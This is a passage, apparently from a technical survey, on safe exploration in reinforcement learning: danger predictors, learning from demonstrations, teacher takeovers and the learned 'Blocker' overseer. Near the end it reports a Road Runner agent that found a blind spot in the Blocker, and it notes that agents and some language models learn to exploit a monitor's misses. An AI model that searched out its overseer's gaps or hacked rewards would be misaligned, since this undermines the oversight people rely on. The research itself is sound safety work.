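Forgetting here is the reward that an agent loses between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of the reward it gained by learning. The safety cost is the number of steps above the speed limit for the running robot and the degrees of tilt for the mug. The arm's costs varied so much between runs that small differences mean little.

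CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The cost jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. Coursey and colleagues took this second jump as evidence that CPO had forgotten the safety rule, whereas the first might only have reflected an unfamiliar task. Safe EWC had no such jumps, but its arm completed only 14% of its tasks and may have avoided the mug simply by doing very little.

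They also tried protecting only the parameters associated with low safety costs, leaving the agent free to forget unsafe behaviour, but this barely reduced violations. They concluded that existing methods do not solve the problem and that future ones should preserve safety rules explicitly. They tested only algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, apart from a version of PPO with stored experience, which ran out of memory on the larger tasks. The parking experiment suggests that agents with large replay buffers might forget more slowly.

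### Newer danger predictors

Danger predictors have the same data problem as the agents they protect. As a policy improves, failures become rare, so a predictor trained on recent experience gets almost only safe examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore kept safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and drew a fixed share of every batch from each, much as Lipton and colleagues had done.

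Their predictor estimates whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure over the next H steps. It adjusts risky actions before the robot carries them out, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward, and a separate training term teaches the policy to need fewer adjustments. In simulation, this made the robot more robust to noise and pushes than PPO alone. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the predictor was harder to train and often too cautious, so a warning can come too early.

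Mani and colleagues used a network to estimate how many steps remain before an unsafe state. They gave this estimate to the agent as an extra input, rather than using it as a penalty or a filter, and the agent learns for itself how to use it. For algorithms that learn from fresh experience, they discarded data from older policies to keep the predictions relevant. This could also discard examples of failures that the agent no longer produces.

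A predictor can also lack data on the actions it has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes safety predictors trained on the behaviour of a cautious policy, which might never grasp a bag. Such a predictor has little basis for evaluating a robot that drags the bag across a table.

Some recent systems freeze the predictor before the agent starts training. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses a model that reads images and text to predict types of robot failure, and turns the predictions into bounded penalties. A frozen predictor cannot forget hazards during training, but it also cannot learn new ones. *FIERCE* (2026) also uses predicted failure risk as a training penalty, but it updates its predictor between rounds and holds it fixed while the policy learns.

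The driving system in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* is the closest descendant of intrinsic fear. Its fear signal combines the predicted chance of a violation with the predictor's uncertainty, and the system subtracts a multiple of it from the learning target. When the signal exceeds a threshold during training, an expert takes over, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls in unfamiliar situations, so the expert takes over sooner.

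The researchers tested it on 100 recorded traffic scenes that they had made more dangerous. It collided in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for an older method with a learned fear signal and 43.8% for soft actor-critic. Learned fear seems to help, but much of the further gain may come from the expert. In another test, the older method collided more often when the car was switched to a new route, so its fear signal did not fully protect it in unfamiliar conditions.

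All these predictors need examples of failure, and most get them from the agent's own mistakes. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues supplied the examples in advance in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025). They recorded 38 short sequences of an agent approaching a deadly street and 38 of it moving elsewhere, and trained a memory network to recognise the dangerous ones. A new agent then received a penalty whenever its recent steps resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

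With low and medium penalty thresholds, episodes lasted an average of 129 and 135 steps out of a maximum of 150, compared with 115 for PPO without fear. Agents with and without fear almost never reached the goal, so longer episodes mostly mean later deaths. An earlier version that learned from single images cut the average to 61 steps. Its constant small penalty gave the agent the same reason to die early as the stairwell robot that falls on purpose.

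The agents' average reward never exceeded 0.001, while an existing method that relied on a known good policy scored 0.769. Examples of danger helped the agents stay alive longer but barely helped them find the goal.

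## Learning from demonstrations of safe behaviour

Sanchez and colleagues needed recordings of an agent walking into danger, but recordings of safe behaviour are usually easier to collect. A person can steer the stairwell robot along the long route a few times, and the recorded states and actions give the robot a way to the goal before it has tried any actions itself.

### Demonstrations as starting estimates

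The simplest way to use a demonstration is to fill in the agent's Q-function before it starts learning. The last step of the long route earns 19, so a designer can enter 19 for the last demonstrated action, 18 for the one before it, and so on down to 12 for the first. If all other estimates start at zero, the robot follows the demonstrated route from its first crossing, except when it explores.

García and Fernández describe methods of this kind that drastically reduced how often an agent in a grid world ran into obstacles. They warn that setting the starting estimates is easy in a table but may be very difficult or impossible in a more complex representation. Exploration can also take the agent to states for which it has no information. If random moves take the robot to the edge of the stairwell, where the estimate for every action is still zero, it is as likely to step off as to turn back.

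Designers can also take starting estimates from a related task the agent has already learned. This helps only if the agent could learn the first task safely, which García and Fernández note is not always possible.

### Similarity to a demonstration as a potential

Brys and colleagues (2015) used demonstrations to define a potential, a number whose change over each step is added to the agent's reward. The potential depends on both state and action. It is highest when the agent does what the demonstrator did in the same state, and it falls along a bell curve as the agent's state gets further from the nearest one where the demonstrator took that action. On a grid, if the curve has a standard deviation of one square, the potential is 1 on the demonstrated square, 0.61 one square away and 0.14 two squares away.

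A single recording therefore also guides the agent on nearby squares that the demonstrator never visited. As with other potentials that depend on the action, the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. This leaves the best policy unchanged, so a bad demonstration cannot mislead the agent forever. It also means that the stairwell robot will not stay on the long route after a good demonstration of it, because the task's own reward still favours the short route.

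### Replacing exploration with a teacher's flights

A recording also shows how the environment responds to actions. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, used this information to build a model of the environment and plan in it. They were working on an autonomous helicopter. They objected to E³, an algorithm that deliberately seeks out states its model predicts poorly until the model is accurate, because some of those states lead to a crash. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored too aggressively, moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

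Their algorithm has three steps:

1. A teacher performs the task while the system records the states and actions.
2. The algorithm fits a model to all the recordings so far and finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, in that model.
3. The algorithm runs this policy on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the new recording to its data and returns to step 2.

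The algorithm never explores on purpose, because every test is its best current attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng believed that such attempts tend to be safer than deliberate exploration. Of the many dozens of policies they had flown, none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had.

### Why a limited number of tests is enough

Abbeel and Ng proved that, with high probability, the algorithm ends with a policy almost as good as the teacher's, or better. The number of demonstrations and tests it needs grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. The argument runs as follows:

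- The teacher's recordings make the model accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so the model predicts the teacher's return correctly. Later data do not spoil this.
- The new policy is the best one in the model, so its predicted return is at least as high as the teacher's.
- If the new policy does clearly worse than the teacher in the real test, the model must have overestimated it.
- The model can make that mistake only if the policy is reasonably likely to reach states and actions whose results the model predicts badly.
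- The test provides data about those states and actions. After enough visits the model predicts them well, so the algorithm eventually runs out of ways to fail.

The fourth step relies on a result called the Simulation Lemma. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most ε within some set of states and actions, and the policy leaves that set with probability at most η. The predicted and real returns then differ by at most

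H²εR_max + ηHR_max

H is the number of steps in a trial and R_max is the highest reward for a step. With 100 steps, rewards of up to 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the prediction is off by at most 2 points. The model can be completely wrong about states the policy rarely visits.

The numbers of demonstrations given by the proof are far too large to be practical. For a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and rewards of up to 1, the formula requires about 35 trillion demonstrations to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95% confidence. But the proof does establish that deliberate exploration is unnecessary. Abbeel and Ng also extended the proof to a class of systems with continuous states, which includes a helicopter model from earlier work.

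The theorem limits how many tests fail but not how much damage a failed test does, and a first failure that destroys the helicopter ends the testing. The theorem also compares policies by return, not by number of accidents. Suppose the teacher demonstrates the long route and the model wrongly predicts solid floor along the whole short one. The robot tries the short route and averages a return of 15.80, compared with the teacher's 12. The algorithm therefore stops with a policy under which the robot falls once in every 100 crossings, although the teacher never fell.

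An autonomous helicopter trained from demonstrations later performed aerobatic manoeuvres that a Stanford University publications page describes as "well beyond the abilities of all but the best human pilots".

### A search that started from safe teachers

The Reinforcement Learning Competition had entries hover a simulated helicopter. The wind changed between test runs, so each entry had to adapt during the run, and a crash received the same penalty as the worst possible flying for the rest of the episode. In *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Martín H. and de Lope (2009) presented the method they had developed for the 2008 contest. An updated version won the 2009 contest.

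Martín H. and de Lope evolve neural networks that fly the helicopter. Their method tests a population of networks, keeps the better ones, and produces new ones by combining them or changing their weights slightly. They put several existing teacher policies into the first population, including one supplied with the contest software that hovered poorly but did not crash. An ordinary evolutionary search starts with random networks, most of which would crash. According to García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, Martín H. and de Lope also allowed only tiny changes to the teacher policies, to reduce the chance of testing an unsafe one.

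The runner-up did better in 19 of the 20 test runs but crashed in the other. Its safeguard switched to a fallback policy whenever the helicopter entered a dangerous state. Its designers had optimized the fallback to hover well in still air, and it could not save the helicopter in time. After the contest, they used the supplied policy as the fallback instead, a less skilled but more robust teacher, and the helicopter did not crash in 300 further runs.

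The winner's lack of crashes is encouraging, but it was tested in few runs. A controller that crashes in one run out of ten on average would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash.

### Where demonstrations stop helping

García and Fernández thought the teacher's skill heavily limits what an agent can learn from demonstrations. The limit is strictest when the agent only copies the teacher. An agent that learns a model can do better than its teacher, and Abbeel and Ng noted that even bad demonstrations are enough if they visit good parts of the state space. A clumsy helicopter pilot who drifts through many positions might therefore provide more useful data than an expert who hovers perfectly still.

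Copying also lets small errors build up. Suppose an agent miscopies its teacher on 1 in 10,000 steps, and a single mistake takes it to states that the teacher never visited, where it stays lost. On average, it spends about half a step off the demonstrated path in a 100-step task and about 48 steps in a 1,000-step task. Making the task ten times longer increases the time off the path almost a hundredfold, because the agent has more chances to get lost and more time to stay lost.

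Expert demonstrations are least useful after the agent has made a mistake, because experts rarely make the mistakes the agent has to recover from. The agent could explore to learn how to recover, but this exposes it again to the danger that the demonstrations were meant to avoid.

The agent can detect when it reaches a state unlike those in the demonstrations. García and Fernández store the demonstrated states and count a new state as known if it lies within a set distance of the nearest stored one. Their agent then makes small random changes to the teacher's actions to look for improvements. Larger changes find new routes sooner but take the agent into unknown states more often, where it returns to the teacher's behaviour.

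The method assumes that no known state is a hazard. Whether this is true depends on how close to a demonstrated state the designer requires a state to be to count as known. If a demonstrator walked one square away from the stairwell's edge and the limit is two squares, the edge counts as known even though nobody has been there.

### What recordings of failure add

An agent trained only on recordings of safe behaviour cannot tell a hazard from a harmless place that nobody happened to visit. It has to either guess or treat both as dangerous, which makes it too cautious. Recordings of failure provide the missing examples of hazards.

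*Recovery RL* (2020) uses previously collected data to learn which zones lead to safety violations before the agent starts on its task. It then trains a task policy to maximise reward alone, and a recovery policy that takes over when a violation is likely and guides the agent back to safety. Because the two policies are separate, the designer does not have to find a penalty that balances reward against safety.

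*Recovery RL* compares this method with five earlier ones that handled reward and safety together, through constraints or shaped rewards. The tests covered six simulated tasks and an obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot. The method balanced task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more on the robot, though these figures don't mean it avoided violations completely. Someone also has to collect the failures first, which is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable with a real stairwell.

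### Learning only from actions the data support

A designer who has no examples of failure can restrict the agent to behaviour that appears in safe data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* does this with a behaviour policy, which chooses the actions throughout training and is assumed to visit only safe states. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to discover a better policy.

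Ordinary Q-learning is risky with such data because it uses the highest estimate in the next state, even if that estimate belongs to an action that nobody has tried. The new method replaces this maximum with a weighted average of a special kind:

y = r + γλ ln Σ π_b(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ)

Here y is the learning target, and π_b(a′|s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a′ in the next state s′, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. The sum runs over all actions available in s′. The number λ sets how strongly the behaviour policy influences the result.

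Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. The first has an estimated value of 5, and the second has a mistaken estimate of 10. Ordinary Q-learning would value the next state at 10, while the new formula gives 5.9 if λ is 1 and 5.1 if λ is 5.

The finished policy weighs actions in the same way, multiplying each behaviour probability by exp(Q/λ) and rescaling. In the example, it would choose the mistaken action 60% of the time if λ is 1, but only about 3% of the time if λ is 5. The restriction is therefore a strong preference, not a ban, and its strength depends on the designer's choice of λ.

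The researchers tested the method on FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice, and on Cart Pole. FrozenLake gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for falling into a hole. For one version, they wrote a behaviour policy by hand that never chose an action leading into a hole, which required knowing where the holes were. Ordinary Q-learning and the new method both learned from this policy and outperformed it. The new method learned faster and more steadily, while ordinary Q-learning overestimated the value of squares near the holes.

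In Cart Pole, the researchers counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe, although the episode ended only at 12. When the agent could only push left or right, the method consistently reached the best possible performance. It did poorly when it had to infer the safe policy from recordings and choose from a continuous range of forces. They blamed errors in the inferred policy, which made the agent overly conservative.

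The version that learns from recordings makes no unsafe visits during training because it never acts. The version that acts is only as safe as its behaviour policy, and the researchers allow it a small chance of an unsafe visit. The trained Cart Pole policies still had some unsafe episodes, though generally fewer than other methods with similar returns.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

An agent that stays within safe data may never find the best policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the agent explore beyond that data as long as it can still hand control to a cautious policy. This policy comes from a simulator or recorded data, and it must be safe but need not perform especially well.

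The designer sets a budget for the total safety cost of an episode. Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the agent takes its proposed action and the cautious policy acts from then on. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent goes ahead when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy acts instead when it is 5.

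SOOPER adds a margin to the estimate wherever its learned model of the environment is uncertain. This margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the cautious policy has to step in less often. The agent practises risky behaviour inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there, so it has a reason to avoid the handover whenever it can safely collect more reward by itself.

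Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost of every training episode stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the cautious policy meets the budget under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. It also assumes that the environment changes smoothly, within known limits, and that the model's uncertainty ranges contain the true values.

On five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training. It also did at least as well on each task as any other method that stayed within the budget. In another test, the cautious policy came from 2 million recorded steps, and SOOPER again improved on that policy without exceeding the budget.

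They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car's final reward was roughly twice that of the cautious policy, and it met the constraint throughout. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, but the constraint is a budget, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally hit a tyre. Wendl and colleagues left for future work both stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets, which a robot would need if a fall could destroy it.

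### Exploring along the edge of the data

The most useful new data often come from just beyond the states that the recordings cover well. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) designed a shaped reward that sends an agent to the edge of that coverage and keeps it moving there. They train the policy entirely in a simulator and then freeze it, so engineers can test its behaviour before it collects real data.

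The method needs a function U(s) that gives an upper limit on the simulator's error in each state s. The designer picks a moderate level of uncertainty, U_mid, as the edge to explore. If the agent were rewarded just for being at that level, it could collect the reward by staying in one spot, which Roknilamouki and colleagues call parking.

Their reward has two parts. The first rewards the agent for moving towards the chosen level from either side. It behaves almost like a change in potential, so it cancels over a loop and gives the agent no reason to keep moving once it has arrived. The second rewards the agent for moving along the edge in a particular direction. If the edge is a circle with a radius of 0.2 and U changes by 2 per unit of distance there, one lap gives a reward of about 2 × 2π × 0.2 ≈ 2.5 before weighting. The circling is intentional here, unlike in the bicycle example, where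 rewarding it ruined the journey.

The method was tested on a simulated point moving across a square towards a goal, with 60 steps per episode and five repetitions. The agent spent about 10% of its time near the edge of the uncertain region early in training and more than 75% by the end, when it still reached the goal in almost every episode. With a reward for uncertainty alone, the agent visited only a small part of the edge on its way to the goal.

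The agent made unsafe moves into the uncertain region during training, and their rate fell to zero in all five repetitions only by the end. These moves did no damage because training was simulated, and the researchers did not test the finished policy on a real machine. In more than two dimensions, there is no single direction to follow around the edge, so the agent might keep repeating one narrow loop.

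The researchers also wrote the uncertainty function by hand for this experiment. In practice, a designer would have to estimate it from data and check it against known errors. If the estimate were too low near a real stairwell, the edge the robot learned to circle could lie beyond the top step.

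## Teachers who advise or block actions

A teacher who is present during training can correct a robot as it heads for the top of a staircase, whereas a map of the danger has to be right before training starts. García and Fernández's survey describes one arrangement in which the agent asks for advice when it is unsure, and another in which the teacher watches and steps in. The teacher doesn't have to be an expert at the task in either arrangement.

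Asking takes up less of the teacher's time, but it works only if the agent can tell when it needs help.

### Asking when the estimates are close

In 1997, Clouse proposed two rules for when a learning agent should ask a teacher for advice. The first has the agent ask on a fixed share of steps, spread evenly over training. The second has it ask when its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state are nearly equal, because it then has little reason to prefer any action. The teacher names the action it would take, and the agent carries it out and learns from the reward as if it had chosen the action itself.

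García and Fernández explain that the second rule works badly in mazes, where squares are so well connected that the true values of all the actions are close together. On the stairwell robot's floor, for example, a step the wrong way loses 1 point and the step back loses another, so the worst action on an ordinary square is worth only about 2 points less than the best. If the designer tells the robot to ask whenever the gap is below 3, it will keep asking on ordinary squares even after its estimates are perfect.

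The same rule can make the robot stop asking too early at the edge. Suppose the teacher twice leads it safely along the short route. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, the estimate for the last step rises to 1.9 and then to 3.61. The gap is now above 3, so the robot stops asking on the one square where it can fall. The gap between Q-values indicates how much the choice seems to matter, but not how much the agent knows about it.

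### Asking in unfamiliar states

PI-SRL, the 2012 algorithm in which García and Fernández distinguished known from unknown states, bases risk on unfamiliarity instead. The risk is 0 if the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state is below a threshold. Otherwise it is 1, and the teacher takes over until the agent is back in a known state. The teachers in their experiments were software controllers that were safe but far from optimal.

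The algorithm has two stages:

1. The memory starts empty, so the teacher makes every decision at first. Each time the agent meets an unknown state, the algorithm stores that state with the teacher's action. In known states the agent repeats the action stored for the nearest state.
2. The agent adds random noise to the stored actions, and the algorithm keeps a changed action if it turned out better than expected, provided the whole episode earned within 5% of the best total so far.

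In the first stage of PI-SRL, the agent flies part of the time rather than only recording the teacher. García and Fernández also tried storing everything the teacher did in 100 helicopter flights. This gave them 600,000 examples, but an agent that copied the nearest one kept crashing. PI-SRL needed fewer than 50,000, probably because its memory included the states that the agent's own small errors led to.

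They set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher performs the task. The amount of noise sets the level of risk, and they advised starting with almost none and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is too high. They tested the method on four simulated tasks:

| Task | What counts as a failure | Cautious settings | Setting with the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
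| Parking a car | Hitting a wall or an obstacle | No failures, about as good as the teacher | 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, on average |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Dropping the pole or leaving the track | Fewer failures, lower reward | More failures, higher reward |
| Hovering a helicopter | Crashing | No failures, weak performance | Near-optimal, with few crashes |
| Running a company in a business game | Going bankrupt | No failures, weak performance | Near-optimal, with few bankruptcies |

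In the parking task, the best setting raised the average reward from the teacher's 4.75 per trial to about 6.1, but the car collided in about one trial in six. Even more noise increased the collisions and lowered the reward. The teacher drove the long way round an obstacle. PI-SRL first found a shorter path that passed closer to the obstacle, then an even shorter one on the other side. Its limited memory dropped the examples it used least, so it eventually lost the teacher's route.

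PI-SRL still compared well with the alternatives. In the helicopter task, the evolutionary method that won the 2009 contest earned slightly more reward but crashed far more often. Another method, which learned the probability of failure from experience, went bankrupt too rarely in the business game to learn what leads to bankruptcy.

The method's safety depends on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering after the first stage, the car collided repeatedly even without exploration. Safety also depends on the initial policy. A helicopter that started from a policy with occasional crashes still learned to hover almost optimally, though it crashed more while learning. One that started from a policy that crashed on nearly every flight improved but ended up hovering poorly.

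### A gradual handover

A sharp threshold can bring the teacher in too late. If the helicopter enters an unknown state just before it hits the ground, the best advice can no longer save it. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the handover gradual. At each step, the teacher acts with probability

risk(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d/θ − 1) − 1))

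The number k sets how sharply the risk rises with distance, and as k grows, the curve approaches the old sharp threshold. With k = 6, the teacher acts 12% of the time at half the threshold distance, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times the threshold. With k = 1, the teacher acts half the time even in a state identical to one in memory, so the agent gets little chance to improve. The formula printed in the paper has a sign that shifts the curve the other way, but these percentages follow the version described in the paper's text.

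This version also skips the separate first stage. It starts with an empty memory, and the teacher does nearly everything until the memory fills up.

In the helicopter task and the business game, the new version had no failures with k at 1, 3 or 6, but failures returned at 12. With k = 6, the agent earned about as much reward as PI-SRL. The helicopter result covers 10 runs of 5,000 flights each, which is much stronger evidence than the contest's 20 test runs. The true crash rate for that setting is probably below 1 in 17,000.

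However, García and Fernández took the amount of noise from their earlier experiments, where it had produced PI-SRL's best reward but also some crashes. The crash-free runs therefore relied partly on information from experiments that had included crashes. The method also requires a safe teacher, a meaningful way to measure distance between states, and an environment in which similar actions in similar states have similar effects, which is not true at the edge of a stairwell.

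An agent may also request advice more often than a person could give it. PI-SRL entered unknown states on an average of 667 of the 6,000 steps in a helicopter flight. García and Fernández used software teachers because a human might have to answer every few seconds for hours.

### Blocking actions before they happen

An agent that decides when to ask for advice can run into a hazard without detecting that it needs help. The survey also covers systems in which the teacher decides when to step in. In one, a person watching a robot presses a joystick button to punish it, steers it to a better position, then lets it continue. García and Fernández noted that these systems had no rule for when the teacher should act, and that constant watching might take too much time or money.

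In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and colleagues tried to make constant watching affordable by training a program to take over from the person. Their scheme has three steps:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.
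2. The researchers pause the game and train a neural network, called the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker replaces the person. The game runs at full speed, and the Blocker goes on checking every action for as long as the agent acts.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so a designer can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent is free enough to learn the game.

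The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games, with a human oversight phase of about four and a half hours. They chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise danger but didn't have to play well. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Substitute for a blocked action | Result with blocking |
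|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

### Penalised but not blocked

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could carry out the catastrophic action. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so other rewards could never outweigh a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, their algorithm limited every reward to 1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty.

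These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to approach zero in any of the games. The blocked agents also scored much better and seemed to learn faster.

In a further test in Pong, the researchers traced the problem to forgetting. After mastering the game, the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. It made more attempts when the researchers removed the randomness from its choices but let it keep learning. When they stopped the learning but kept the randomness, the attempts fell to about one in 330 episodes. When they removed both, the agent made no attempts. The Blocker made the blocked agent's attempts harmless, while the penalised agent had to cause catastrophes to relearn to avoid them.

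A teacher who blocks a catastrophic action prevents harm that a penalty would only punish afterward. The agent can learn to avoid the action without carrying it out, because it receives the penalty for proposing it. If a teacher blocks the stairwell robot's last step along the edge, this closes the short route, and the designer no longer needs a penalty above 380 to make the long route the better choice. A small penalty for each blocked attempt is still useful, because it discourages the robot from walking up to the edge and having to turn back.

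### An agent that found a gap in the Blocker

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Its task was simple because it only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Road Runner, the agent could die in more ways and had something to gain from finding them.

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player. An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment on the first level and replaying part of it than by playing the harder second level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost as high as it was without oversight, probably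 because the Blocker had learned too little about that part of the screen to recognise the danger.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

If a catastrophe brings an agent more reward, the agent will in effect search for the Blocker's mistakes, because it gains whenever it tries a catastrophic action that the Blocker misses. Similarly, some language models learn the reward hacks that a monitor misses. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a person could do further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

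### How much human time blocking takes

The human time needed to train a Blocker is the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe, multiplied by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The number of observations per catastrophe was small because an untrained agent keeps attempting catastrophes. A trained Pong agent attempts one in about 100,000 observations, so if the person had overseen such an agent from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. Training the Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is better behaved.

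The researchers had this problem in Space Invaders. After the person blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three would take 70 hours. To avoid this, they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, which is easy in a simulator but may be harder with a real robot.

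A short version of *Trial without Error*, published in 2018, gives figures for Space Invaders that seem inconsistent. It reports that labelling about 40,000 frames took 4 hours, and that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours at that rate. At 10,000 frames an hour, 5 million frames would take 500 hours.

The two figures probably count different things. According to the long version, the Space Invaders agent chose an action once every four frames. If the 40,000 are decisions and the 5 million are game frames, the training contained 1.25 million decisions, which would take 125 hours. Neither version confirms this. Either way, the Blocker saved more than 95% of the labour.

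The saving would be much harder to achieve in a larger game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can die by walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take at least a year; at 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half. They concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale, and suggested calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. This brings back the problem of recognising when to ask, and they warned that such a system must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

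### Learning from takeovers on real robots

Recent robot systems need much less training, which makes human oversight more practical. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world within 15 minutes. The tasks were to move forward without hitting anything, including people who might suddenly step in front, and to follow a person at a set distance.

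A person accompanies the robot and takes over the controls when it is about to do something wrong. There is no reward function at all. When the person takes over, the algorithm moves the Q-value of the person's action towards 1 and the Q-value of the robot's interrupted action towards −1. On all steps, including those where nobody intervened, it also applies the usual Q-learning update with the reward left out:

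Q(s, a) ← γ max Q(s′, a′)

This spreads the values to earlier steps. A separate term trains the robot to imitate the person's actions. A takeover therefore blocks the robot's action, demonstrates an alternative and penalizes the robot, and nobody has to choose the size of the penalty.

The update spreads approval to earlier steps more readily than disapproval. Suppose the person pulls the robot back from the stairwell. Stepping off now has a value near −1 and stepping back a value near 1. The update uses the higher value, so it favors the previous step, which brought the robot to the edge. The robot learns what to do at the edge, but this update doesn't teach it to stay away. That is adequate if the robot reliably copies the person's last-moment correction, but it leaves little room for error.

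Peng and colleagues also ran tests in a driving simulator, with a trained program in place of the person. The program took over whenever the agent chose an action that the program itself would have been very unlikely to choose. After 40,000 steps, the agents that learned from takeovers performed far better than ordinary reinforcement learners, which had learned almost nothing useful. The program crashed in about 10% of its own drives, so its takeovers could not guarantee safety.

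### A learned agent that decides when to help

Human takeovers can still fill much of a training session. HIL-SERL is a widely used system in which an operator corrects a robot arm while it learns. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that the HIL-SERL operator controlled the arm for 54% of all training steps. In their own system, from October 2026, a second learning agent, called the scheduler, decides when to help.

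The scheduler repeatedly chooses which of three controllers will run the arm next:

- the robot's own policy, which is still learning;
- trajectory correction, which steers the arm back to a point on the path of a successful demonstration;
- CodePolicy, a program that builds a plan from ready-made moves, such as opening the gripper, using the estimated positions of objects.

The chosen controller runs until it finishes or reaches a limit, and then the scheduler chooses again. The scheduler learns with a version of the deep Q-network. Its reward is the task's reward minus a fixed penalty for each call to one of the two helpers and a further penalty that grows with how long a controller runs. These penalties train the scheduler to return control to the robot once the robot can do the task.

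The system regularly sets aside periods in which the robot must act without help, because a scheduler that always called a reliable helper could not detect that the robot had improved. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The system lengthens these periods after a series of passes and shortens them after safety failures. The robot also learns from everything the helpers do.

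Lin and colleagues compared four systems on a real robot arm. The five tasks were moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

| System | How it decides to intervene | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | An operator decides | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | Guidance and recovery based on one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
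| UniIntervene | A detector, trained beforehand, looks for a sustained fall in estimated value | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | The scheduler learns during training | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The drop in human control is very large, but the gain in success is less certain. It amounts to 18 more successes in 300 test episodes, and the older UniIntervene did slightly better at wiping the whiteboard.

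The robot needed about as much help under UniIntervene++ as under HIL-SERL, but most of it no longer came from a person. The helpers and the human together controlled 56% of training steps, compared with 54% for the human operator under HIL-SERL. The combined share fell as the robot improved. In the ring task, the robot's own policy ran for 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

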